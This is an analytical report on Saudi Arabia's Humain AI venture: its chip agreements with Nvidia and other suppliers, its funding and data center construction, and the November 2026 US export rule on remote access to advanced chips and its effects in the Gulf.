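Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman founded Humain under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which owned all of it until 2026. On 1 November, eleven days before Huang resigned, the state oil company Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of 49%. The deal involved about $2.6 billion in cash contributions during 2026, plus AI and digital assets from Aramco, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). PIF and Aramco said when they announced the plan a year earlier that they would combine their AI programs in Humain to help make the kingdom a global AI hub. Aramco also expects to be a customer, running AI for its industrial operations on Humain's computers.

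Besides computing power, Humain sells an Arabic language model called ALLAM, a chatbot built on it, an office software platform and a line of AI laptops. But the data centers will cost far more than the rest, and the company's targets are mostly about them. Its original roadmap was for 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, when it hoped to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power, Fortune reported. By November 2026 the target for 2030 had risen to 3 GW. Humain would have to open about 60 MW every month to reach it, and its whole October 2026 plan with Nvidia is equal to six weeks of openings at that rate.

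Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, said in 2025 that the full project could cost $77 billion, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. It is unclear how much capacity that would buy. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE costs about $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips. At that price, $77 billion would pay for roughly the 1.9 GW target. Buildings without chips are much cheaper, so the figure could also be the cost of constructing the buildings for all 6.6 GW.

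### The Nvidia agreements, May 2025 to October 2026

According to NVIDIA, the first agreement, from May 2025, was for up to 500 MW of data center capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Amin planned to put these in a 50 MW data center opening in 2026 and to start buying chips within 30 days, according to the business news site EnterpriseAM.

The plan for 600,000 chips followed on 19 November 2025. The chips would need about 1.9 GW of power. The Commerce Department authorized 35,000 chips that day, about one-seventeenth of the planned total. If the purchases were spread evenly over the plan's three years, they would come to nearly 17,000 GPUs a month, and the licence would cover about two months of them.

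The gap between the plan and the licence is probably smaller than that, because Humain does not plan to put all the chips in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN (2025) announced "up to" 600,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia and in the United States, where it would build data centers with the American company Global AI. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* notes that the US sites were an addition to the May plan. Chips that stay in the United States need no export licence. Humain did not say how it would divide the GPUs between the two countries, but if half went to American sites, the rest would be about nine times the licensed quantity instead of 17 times.

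On the same day, Elon Musk appeared on stage with Huang and announced a 500 MW data center for his AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). It would hold about 160,000 GPUs and be xAI's first large site outside the United States. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reported that the parties signed only a framework agreement. The data center's first cluster would use the 18,000 GB300s from the May agreement, so adding up Humain's announcements would count those chips twice.

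Uncertainty about Saudi access to US chips had held up the xAI agreement, according to a New York Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*. This is good evidence that US export policy can delay a Saudi project, and the delay came a year before Nvidia's leadership crisis.

A third agreement that day was with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which would install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in a new "AI Zone" in Riyadh. The zone would also use Amazon's own chips. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) links the project to a joint plan to invest more than $5 billion in the kingdom. By September 2026, AWS and Humain had a deal for a 50 MW zone with room for about 16,000 GPUs, around a tenth of the announced maximum, though this may be only a first stage.

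The October 2026 plan was much smaller and much more specific than the earlier ones. Humain would start installing the 14 MW of B300s in the last quarter of 2026. The Vera Rubin GPUs would follow, with 50 MW for the unnamed US customer by June 2027 and 20 MW for Humain's own cloud service in July or August. EconoTimes notes that Humain gave no contract value and did not say whether the 84 MW counted toward its earlier targets.

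Some of it clearly repeats an earlier announcement. Humain's cloud had 1.1 MW in operation on 1 September and the company planned to expand it to 35.1 MW by 2027, as Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*, reported. The October plan accounts for that increase exactly:

1.1 MW + 14 MW + 20 MW = 35.1 MW

So only the 50 MW for the US customer seems to have been new in October.

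### From announced chips to installed chips

Humain's chip numbers differ enormously between announcement, order, export licence and installation. An announcement commits a company to very little, especially if it includes the words "up to". An order has a quantity, a price and a delivery date. A licence lets the exporter ship the chips but doesn't oblige anyone to buy them. Only installed chips can be used.

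| Stage | Nvidia chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Up to 600,000 | Three-year plan to late 2028, including US sites |
| Ordered, or close to it | About 24,000 | 18,000 GB300s from the first phase and 6,000 B300s from October 2026 |
| Licensed | The equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | US authorization of November 2025 |
| Running in Humain's public cloud | About 500 | 1.1 MW in September 2026, at 2.3 kilowatts per GPU |

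The figure for orders is the least certain, because neither Humain nor Nvidia has published a contract. Futuriom's *NVIDIA & AMD Score AI Hub Deals in Saudi Arabia* (2025) describes the 18,000 GB300s as a purchase. The B300s also seem settled, since only the Vera Rubin projects were subject to final agreements.

The figure of 500 is a minimum for installed chips, since it would not include a cluster for xAI, which would be separate from Humain's public cloud. In December 2025, Amin said his staff were working to bring the first Nvidia shipment online before the new year (Ismail, 2025, *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs*).

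Humain says that customers use more than 90% of its cloud's capacity, and Middle East AI News takes this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. That is probably true at the current size, but it is weak evidence that customers will want 3,000 MW, because the cloud has only 1 MW of capacity and its 500 GPUs are easy to fill. One of the first customers is the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses them for inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

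### Control of every layer

Saudi Arabia wants this spending to bring control over AI technology as well as rent. In the Washington Institute's *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening*, from September 2026, the Gulf analyst Elizabeth Dent describes a shift from buying access to technology toward owning and operating the hardware and software that AI in the region may depend on. That means building data centers on Saudi soil, keeping sensitive data under local control, owning the main Arabic language models and avoiding dependence on any one foreign company. She thinks Riyadh is trying to keep what gives it the most leverage: infrastructure, applications, data and a large number of customers in the region.

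Saudi Arabia is strong at both ends of this chain. The state supplies the land, the electricity and much of the money, and its ministries can provide steady business. Humain owns ALLAM and has persuaded Microsoft to build it into some Microsoft products. The country is weak in the middle of the chain, because it neither designs nor makes advanced chips and has no realistic prospect of doing so by 2030.

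Humain relies on Nvidia for software as well. It planned to train its chatbot's models with Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open AI models, and to use Nvidia's simulation software for the kingdom's giant construction projects. The models are the smaller worry, because Humain can keep using any open model it has downloaded and could switch to another. It also has an agreement with the French company Mistral AI, and other Saudi firms have signed deals with Chinese suppliers.

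Owning the hardware gives Saudi Arabia some protection, but only for as long as the chips last. At 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, 3 GW would power nearly a million GPUs, and replacing them every five years would take almost 200,000 new ones a year. The larger the Saudi network, the more chips it would need from suppliers each year, even after Humain had finished building it.

Much of the planned capacity is also for American companies. xAI would use the 500 MW site, Amazon would run the AI Zone, and the US customer would get 60% of the October plan. These tenants bring in revenue without giving the kingdom much control over AI, but they are politically useful because a US government that stopped the supply of chips would hurt American companies. Dent considers the partnerships good for the United States too, and recommends that Washington offer the kingdom a clear, phased path to more advanced technology,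 with conditions that protect the technology. The UAE received something like that in July 2026. Humain has no published list of requirements for its next licence, which makes it very hard to plan a gigawatt of capacity.

### AMD, Qualcomm and the other suppliers

Humain has taken seriously the advice not to rely on one company, and its most important alternative to Nvidia is AMD. In addition to their 500 MW purchase agreement from May 2025, Humain and AMD formed a joint venture with Cisco that aims to build 1 GW of data center capacity by 2030. According to EnterpriseAM, AMD and Cisco are the venture's minority shareholders and exclusive suppliers, and share in its gains and losses. Unlike an ordinary supplier, AMD therefore has a reason to finish the data centers and to argue for export licences in Washington.

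Luma AI, an American start-up that makes video-generating models, agreed to buy all of the joint venture's first 100 MW, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Humain led a $900 million investment in Luma that same week, so Luma may be paying for some of that capacity with Humain's money. AMD chips are already in use in the kingdom, and the partners plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

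Qualcomm's role is narrower because its 200 MW agreement, on which the law firm Covington (2025) advised, is for inference. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that Adobe is the first software company to move work onto Qualcomm's accelerators, which it uses to caption data. The 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators that Humain has installed are an older model that uses at most about 150 watts each, so together they draw around 0.15 MW, less than a thousandth of the 200 MW target.

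In theory, the AMD joint venture and Qualcomm could supply 1.2 GW, or 40% of the 3 GW that Humain wants by 2030. They could replace Nvidia most easily in running finished models for Saudi ministries, banks and Aramco, because Humain controls the software and users don't deal with the chips directly. They would be much less useful to xAI, which built its training system around Nvidia's GPUs and would have to adapt it. The unnamed US customer asked for Vera Rubin and presumably wants that system rather than a substitute.

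If Nvidia had lost interest in the Gulf after Huang's resignation, Humain could have kept expanding its domestic services but lost some of its American tenants. Since the Nvidia scandal, the bigger risk has seemed to be that Washington would stop issuing licences, in which case none of Humain's American suppliers could help.

### What still needed approval in November 2026

The Vera Rubin phase was the part of Humain's near-term plans most exposed to the crisis. Humain and Nvidia had announced it only three weeks before Huang resigned and still had to complete the agreements. It also probably needs a new licence. The November 2025 authorization limits computing power rather than the number of chips, and Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at about 2.3 to 3.3 times the 4-bit speed of a GB300, depending on the task:

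21,000 Rubin GPUs × 2.3 to 3.3 ≈ 50,000 to 70,000 GB300 equivalents

That is well over Humain's allowance of 35,000, even if it had used none of it. The US customer could apply for a licence for its own share, but the July exemption for American companies covers only their operations in the UAE. The table shows where each commitment stood when Huang resigned, assuming BIS had granted no further licences in private.

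| Commitment | US approval | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| First 18,000 GB300s | Within the 2025 licence | Reported as a purchase |
| 14 MW of B300s | Probably within the 2025 licence | Apparently settled |
| 70 MW of Vera Rubin | Probably needed | Not final |
| Rest of xAI's 500 MW | Needed | Framework agreement only |
| Amazon's AI Zone | Probably needed | Deal for 50 MW, with up to 150,000 GPUs announced |
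| Rest of the 600,000 chips | Needed for those in Saudi Arabia | No order announced |

The chips for the first two rows, about 24,000 GPUs, were fairly safe in November. Nvidia had a licence to ship them and strong reasons to keep its promises during a crisis. It could still have delivered them late, but the B300s were standard products that Humain expected within weeks.

Vera Rubin needed decisions from Nvidia and BIS by about spring 2027 to meet the June date. A new Nvidia chief executive might have reopened the negotiations. Huang's return made that unlikely, but it did not speed up BIS while Congress was investigating the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed. Humain could help its case by naming the US customer, at least to BIS, because a well-known American company with its own security staff would be much easier to approve than an obscure one.

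The crisis could have little direct effect on the projects in the last three rows, which were far from completion and had no orders yet to cancel.

### Money and building sites

In the short run, Humain's funding was more secure than its chip supply. On 8 November, four days before Huang resigned, it signed its two state loans, worth up to $667 million. The loans cover just over half of the financing proposed in a non-binding framework from January 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies. The GPU loan covers about 25 MW, enough for the Blackwell phase and half of the Vera Rubin chips intended for Humain's own cloud.

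Including Aramco's cash, Humain had lined up roughly $3.3 billion in 2026. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, that would build and equip about 86 MW, almost exactly the size of the October plan. The $3.3 billion is only 4% of the $77 billion Amin mentioned. Humain can probably afford what it wants to install by mid-2027, but it has not shown how it will pay for the rest.

Some of the rest could come from private investors. AirTrunk, a data center company owned by Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, agreed in October 2025 to work with Humain on sites in the kingdom, starting with an investment of about $3 billion (Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025)). Humain has also been preparing to sell shares to the public, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) found no definite date or size for the offering.

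PIF's record with other projects is a reason for caution about Humain. It suspended most work on the giant building at the center of New Murabba, a new district of Riyadh with an estimated cost of $50 billion, and the district's completion date has moved from 2030 to 2040, according to a Reuters report in Arab News. This shows that PIF will delay a prestigious project by ten years when money is short, and Humain's 2030 target costs at least as much as New Murabba. The delay could also be good news for Humain, which was receiving new money while the government cut back elsewhere.

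Construction also lags behind the announcements. In October 2026 Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100 MW data center in Riyadh, at an estimated cost of $1 billion excluding chips (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). A contractor won the infrastructure work for a 6 GW campus only that September (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026). At Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, Humain and the developer DataVolt expect their first 100 MW in 2028 (Sharikat Mubasher, *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of 360MW AI Data Center in NEOM*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius may take half of that capacity but has signed only a preliminary agreement (Telecompaper, *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*).

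These dates limit the harm a slow licence can do. If BIS took a year longer than usual to approve chips for Oxagon, Humain might lose no time, because the building would not be ready. But the same delay would seriously disrupt the 50 MW promised to the US customer by June 2027. US approval is therefore the likelier cause of delay in 2027. Money and construction are likelier causes from 2028 onward, when Humain would need tens of billions of dollars and several hundred megawatts of new buildings a year. Damage from Iranian attacks on data centers elsewhere in the Gulf may raise the cost of financing and construction.

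The Nvidia crisis could also make it harder for Humain to raise money. Lenders are less willing to finance GPUs that may not get a licence, and a public share sale depends on investors' interest in AI companies, which fell sharply in November along with Nvidia's shares. If the offering raises less than Humain hoped, PIF and Aramco will bear more of the cost.

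## The November 2026 US rule on chips and remote access

Until November 2026, US export rules controlled where advanced AI chips went but placed few limits on who used them over a network. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best GPUs could usually rent them in another country. On 16 November, four days after Huang resigned, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that requires a licence for many of these rentals. It is an interim final rule, so BIS put it into force on 19 November and is taking public comments afterwards. G42 and Humain rent out computing power, so the rule affects them as suppliers as well as buyers.

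### When renting a chip was not an export

BIS set out its earlier position in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant that hardware, software code or controlled technology left the country, whereas a customer who rented a computer received only the results of its calculations. BIS treated hosted software the same way, so a foreigner could use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code or licence key.

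That was a reasonable distinction in 2009, when companies mostly used the cloud for websites and databases. It made much less sense once the most valuable thing anyone could do with a chip was train an AI model. The result of that calculation is the model itself, so a developer who rents the GPUs gets nearly everything an owner would. (An owner does have more security, because a landlord can cut off a tenant.)

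BIS had already closed part of the gap. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips even outside China. A Chinese cloud company therefore needed a licence to install Nvidia's advanced GPUs in its own data center in Malaysia, but it could rent the same GPUs from a Malaysian company without one.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the Huang affair, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips, McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. US investigators also suspect it of routing chips to China. Smuggling chips to China has been illegal since the first controls in 2022, but renting them to Chinese customers was generally legal, provided that Megaspeed had no Chinese parent and did not deceive its suppliers. If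 most of its Chinese business was rental, much of what alarmed Congress may have been lawful at the time.

### What section 744.24 requires

The main part of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips, ships them from one foreign country to another, or hands them over within a country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data center anywhere in the world will use the chips to give a company based in certain countries a significant volume of computing power. BIS will decide applications case by case, without the presumption of approval that most Gulf buyers received in 2023.

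In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS expects exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including the customers' direct and indirect owners. Nvidia could not sell a large cluster to an unfamiliar cloud company, avoid asking who that company's customers were, and then plead ignorance. But the test applies at the time of the sale, so an exporter who made proper checks and was deceived should be safe.

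The countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. China, including Hong Kong, is by far the most important, but the group also includes Iraq and Lebanon, where a Gulf data center might look for customers. A customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China. The Dubai branch of a Chinese bank would therefore count as Chinese, but an Emirati bank would not count just because it employed a Chinese engineer.

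The rule also covers chips that data centers already own, because a data center can take on new customers long after it buys the chips. If it later starts supplying a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

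Suppose a cloud company in Riyadh rents 150 GB300s to the Saudi branch of a Chinese carmaker. Their total processing performance (TPP) is about 9 million, below the limit of 12 million. If the carmaker asks for 100 more, the total rises to about 15 million. The Riyadh company then needs a licence before it agrees, even though the chips have not moved and BIS may have approved their import a year earlier.

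The Riyadh company could not avoid this by putting the extra 100 GPUs in another building if the two sites were "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that act as a unified whole to share resources, balance work and copy data. Large cloud companies normally run their sites that way. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

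The rule is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers who each rent a small number of chips. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If three unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 100 GB300s in the same data center, each is under the limit but their total is over it, so a cautious operator would count them together.

Some Chinese customers can still rent as many GPUs as they like, because the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which posts a social network shows. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. But the GPUs that rank videos during the day could train a language model at night, so preventing misuse depends on how well the operator monitors what its customers run.

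A data center that was already supplying Chinese companies above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Some press coverage, including Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), wrongly gave the 90-day deadline as the date when the whole rule would take effect. New business has needed a licence since 19 November, apart from a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments already in transit.

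The rule covers the chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Section 744.24 has no minimum share of US content, so it applies to a controlled US chip inside any server, even one made mostly of foreign parts. Many other US export rules exempt a foreign product if American parts make up only a small part of its value.

### How many chips reach 12,000,000 TPP

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Many chips handle several lengths, and BIS uses whichever gives the highest result. BIS ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

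Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A GPU in a GB300 system reaches about 60,000 on 4-bit numbers but only about 40,000 on 8-bit numbers, so the 4-bit figure counts:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GPUs

The table adds AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin's GPUs are roughly 2.3 to 3.3 times as fast as a GB300's at 4-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | TPP of each GPU | GPUs that reach the limit |
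|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI300X | about 20,900 | about 570 |
| Nvidia GB300 (each GPU) | about 60,000 | 200 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin (each GPU) | about 140,000 to 200,000 | about 60 to 90 |

Two hundred GB300 GPUs fill a little under three racks. They would cost about $7 million at the price implied by Humain's Saudi loan and use about 0.6 MW. That is a tiny part of Stargate UAE's first phase, but equal to about 40% of the roughly 500 chips that Humain's public cloud was running in September 2026. A single rack of 72 Vera Rubin GPUs could exceed the limit, depending on which of Nvidia's speed figures BIS accepts.

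The limit still leaves room for serious work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same processing speed. On 760 of them, that would take about five months:

2,800,000 hours ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about 150 days

A company renting just under the limit could therefore slowly reproduce a leading Chinese model from two years earlier, but could not come close to the largest models of 2026, which take far more computing. It could also use a small cluster for a very long time, because TPP measures chip speed, not rental time.

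BIS set the limit in TPP, so fewer GPUs will fit under it as chips improve. Whether this makes the rule stricter is debatable. Fewer, faster chips can do the same amount of work, but an ordinary commercial customer may need more computing each year as AI models grow, and would then reach the limit sooner.

### Five more countries and tighter rules for chip designers

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

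Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the licence if the exporter reports the transaction. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, called this a "five-country carve-out" for the large American cloud companies. It gives them an advantage because, for example, Amazon can fill a data center in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence decision.

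The same requirement helps G42. Southeast Asia competes with the Gulf for data centers, and local companies there now need licences that G42 does not need until at least April 2027. Humain gains less because it also needs licences, but its Malaysian rivals no longer have the advantage of not needing them.

BIS threatened governments as well as companies. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and listed possible penalties, including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. The UAE has the most to lose from a lower status, having joined the favored Country Group A:5 only in July.

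Another part of the rule concerns companies that design chips and pay a factory to make them. Under a January 2025 rule, the factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled chip for AI data centers unless someone shows otherwise. BIS (2026) described three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on BIS having approved the designer, on an approved packaging company, or on the designer meeting criteria for authorization. (Packaging companies mount the finished silicon and test it.)

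The November rule narrows the options for getting chips made for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. The details depend on where the designer is located or where its parent is headquartered. BIS wants more control over companies that might use factories in third countries to make advanced chips they could not buy. Saudi Arabia is one of the places that need a licence, so a chip start-up in Riyadh could find it harder to get its designs made. But the kingdom has no sizeable designer of advanced chips, and this part of the rule has little effect on Humain's present plans.

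### What the repeal of the Diffusion Rule removed

Since May 2025, BIS had refused to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's system of national limits on chip imports. The November rule repealed most of it, including the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control-list entry for model weights. That entry would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to many countries. OpenAI will need to store its models' weights in Abu Dhabi to run them there, so the repeal removes a legal doubt about Stargate UAE, although nobody had enforced the requirement.

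According to Morrison Foerster, two provisions survived: a licence exception that helps companies manufacture advanced chips across several countries, and BIS's claim to authority over foreign-made AI chips that depend on US technology, wherever they are going. A buyer in Riyadh is therefore no freer than before to import a chip from Taiwan.

BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the earlier one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It had been enforcing the earlier requirement all along, so the change mostly made the written law match what exporters were already doing.

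### How the rule affects the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

BIS's summary of the rule names none of the three, so the effect on each depends mainly on its country group.

The restored requirement covers Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which are both in Group D:4. A shipment of GB300s to Humain needed a licence on 19 November, as it had the day before. The rule did not cancel Humain's existing authorization for 35,000 chips or make a new one easier to get. Shipments to Qatar also still need licences, and Qatar's agreement with Washington limits how many chips it can import.

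The restored D:4 requirement does not cover the UAE, which BIS removed from that group in July. The UAE's membership of Group A:5 also suggests that the requirement does not apply, because BIS did not count A:5 members as D-group countries in its older regulation on companies with Chinese parents.

The July exemption for approved UAE buyers also appears to remain in force. BIS does not mention withdrawing it in its summary, and the licence exceptions it removed belonged to the Diffusion Rule, which predates the exemption by 18 months. G42, the Emirati government and the eight approved US companies should therefore still be able to import advanced chips without a licence.

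The rules for other buyers in the UAE are less certain. For the most powerful chips, the July rule relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. If the November rule removed that requirement without naming the UAE in the replacement, an unlisted Emirati company could now import GB300s without a licence, and the list of approved buyers would have lost most of its purpose. BIS probably did not intend this in a rule meant to tighten controls. An exporter with an unlisted customer in Dubai would be wise to get BIS's answer in writing before shipping.

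For the approved buyers, it makes little difference which reading is right, because they can import the chips either way.

| Location of the data center | Licence for a local buyer's chips | Licence for a US company's own chips | Licence for Chinese customers above 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Not if BIS approved the buyer in July; uncertain for others | Not for the eight approved companies | Yes |
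| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The five added countries | Yes | No, if the exporter reports the sale | Yes |

A US cloud company can now move chips more easily to Singapore than to Saudi Arabia, even though BIS has just singled out Singapore as a diversion risk. This is because BIS offered American companies an exemption in the five added countries but not in the D:4 countries. Humain could reasonably ask for the same treatment for its American tenants, since BIS evidently thinks US ownership reduces the risk even in countries it worries about.

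The biggest change for the Gulf is in the last column. Section 744.24 applies to chips that entered the UAE under the July exemption as well as to those under licence. Leber and colleagues had criticized the loss of limits on Chinese remote access. The November rule restores a version of those limits, so the absence of conditions on the chips does not by itself allow G42 to give a Chinese company remote access to a large cluster.

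Section 744.24 is in some respects a weaker safeguard than a licence. A licence can require an operator to report its customers regularly, whereas section 744.24 mostly relies on the operator to notice that it needs a licence and apply. The section also does not cover smaller Chinese customers, and critics see other gaps in how it would work in the Gulf.

G42 should find the rule fairly easy to follow if it has ended its business with China, as it reportedly promised. Its monitoring system would produce the records needed to prove compliance. Humain has published less about how it checks customers, and its cloud is small enough that one medium-sized Chinese tenant could take it over the limit. Neither company's main projects depend on Chinese tenants, so the direct commercial loss is probably small.

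### How far the Nvidia crisis caused the rule

Reporters immediately connected the rule to Huang. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the "first policy response" to the scandal. Lawyers at Wiley Rein called it "long-awaited". Both descriptions can be accurate, because officials may have used the scandal as an opportunity to issue a rule they already wanted.

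There is good evidence that US policymakers wanted to control remote access earlier. In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* told cloud providers to treat helping to train an advanced model for a company based in certain countries as a warning sign. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made screening against unauthorized remote access a condition of selling some chips to China. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access that same month, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026).

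BIS tightened its position again on 31 May 2026, when it told exporters in new guidance to keep seeking licences for chips going to firms with Chinese parent companies, wherever those firms operated (BIS, 2026). Some in the industry had been unsure whether this requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

The rule's length and complexity also suggest that officials started writing it before the scandal. It amends ten parts of the export regulations, sets a numerical limit, and defines terms for networks of data centers. Officials could hardly have written this in the four days after Huang resigned, or even the two weeks after the first newspaper reports.

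The scandal could still have changed the rule's timing and some of its contents. Morrison Foerster says that the industry generally expected some of the changes but not others. Only dated drafts could show whether officials added the unexpected ones in November, when the administration wanted to look tough on diversion, or had planned them earlier without making them public.

BIS's announcement does not mention Nvidia. According to BIS (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is unusual, because BIS normally writes its own rules and agencies rarely publicize that another department did the work. The White House may have wanted to show that the Commerce Department, which faced questions about its handling of Megaspeed, was not in charge of the response. The Commerce Department may also have wanted unhappy companies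 to complain to someone else. Either way, Gulf governments that had built relationships with Commerce officials learned that other parts of the administration could write chip policy too.

Huang's return did not reverse the rule. As far as is publicly known, BIS had not amended it by early December, and Gayed still treated it as in force on 2 December, nine days after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. This fits the view that the scandal affected the rule's timing more than the reasons for it.

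### Industry objections

The most substantial legal objection so far concerns earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about their legal status. Operators relied for years on BIS's published opinion that renting out computing power was not an export. If BIS now treats some of those projects as violations, it will have to explain how that is consistent with its earlier advice. The threat of future restrictions against existing services raises a similar problem, because an operator could lose access to new chips over a contract that was lawful when signed.

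BIS has a reasonable answer for the future, though not for the past. Its advisory opinions interpreted the regulations in force at the time, and an agency can change its regulations. A 90-day transition is also more generous than an immediate ban, but it is short for a data center that has borrowed against a five-year lease with a Chinese tenant.

The other likely dispute is over the 12,000,000 TPP limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on it and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. A cloud company could argue that three racks are too few to threaten national security and that checking the ultimate parent of every customer of that size would cost more than it is worth. Supporters of the rule could reply that a higher limit would let a Chinese developer assemble a large cluster by renting just under the limit from each of several providers.

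Comments close on 19 January 2027. BIS will then have 29 days to change the limit before data centers with existing Chinese customers must have their licences.

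## How China might gain access to US computing power through the Gulf

Under the November rule, a data center needs a licence before it gives a Chinese company a large amount of US computing power, but someone still has to find out who is using the chips. On 19 November 2026, the day the rule took effect, *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026) argued that the Gulf was the next place where the United States was especially exposed. Elizabeth Dent, who once directed Gulf policy at the Pentagon, wrote the essay for Foreign Policy, and the Washington Institute also published it.

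Dent considers the rule the most serious attempt so far to close the loopholes through which Chinese companies have reached US chips. She worries that the best of those chips are now arriving in data centers whose operators have extensive ties with China. China could benefit from the chips without obtaining them, by working through a contractor, a cloud customer, or hardware or software connected to US systems, and the Gulf partner might never know. She therefore thinks promises from Abu Dhabi or Riyadh are not enough, and that outsiders must be able to check who owns a data center company, who its partners are and who can use its machines.

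Her argument does not depend on bad faith by anyone in the Gulf, so it is hard to answer with assurances. But it concerns only exposure and gives little idea of how likely the harm is, since it would hold even if no Chinese company had ever tried to use a Gulf data center.

### Where the gaps are

**Physical diversion.** Smuggling advanced chips from the Gulf to China is clearly illegal, and inspectors can count racks once they are installed. Enforcement is the weak point because BIS polices US export rules worldwide on a small budget. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, wanted Congress to raise that budget from $171 million to $303 million for fiscal year 2026. The extra $132 million would buy only about 3,700 GPUs at the price implied by Humain's Saudi loan, so better enforcement would cost little compared with the hardware it protects.

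**Cloud tenants.** The November rule closed most of the legal gap here, although Chinese customers can still rent a small number of chips without a licence. Verification is now the bigger gap. Dent asks whether Gulf operators can establish who owns a customer and whom it works for, even when it comes through an intermediary. An operator depends heavily on what the customer tells it, and a customer could conceal a Chinese owner.

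**Contractors.** A contract engineer who maintains a cluster may be able to copy what is on it without renting any GPUs. The weights of an advanced model would be the most valuable thing to copy. The November rule covers the supply of computing power to companies, so it does little to prevent this. Stealing a model is already a crime, but that does not oblige operators to guard against it. BIS can create that duty by making staff checks a condition of a licence. G42 has not needed a licence since July, so BIS cannot impose the duty on it this way, which leaves a gap in the law. Humain does need a licence, but its security conditions are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover contractors.

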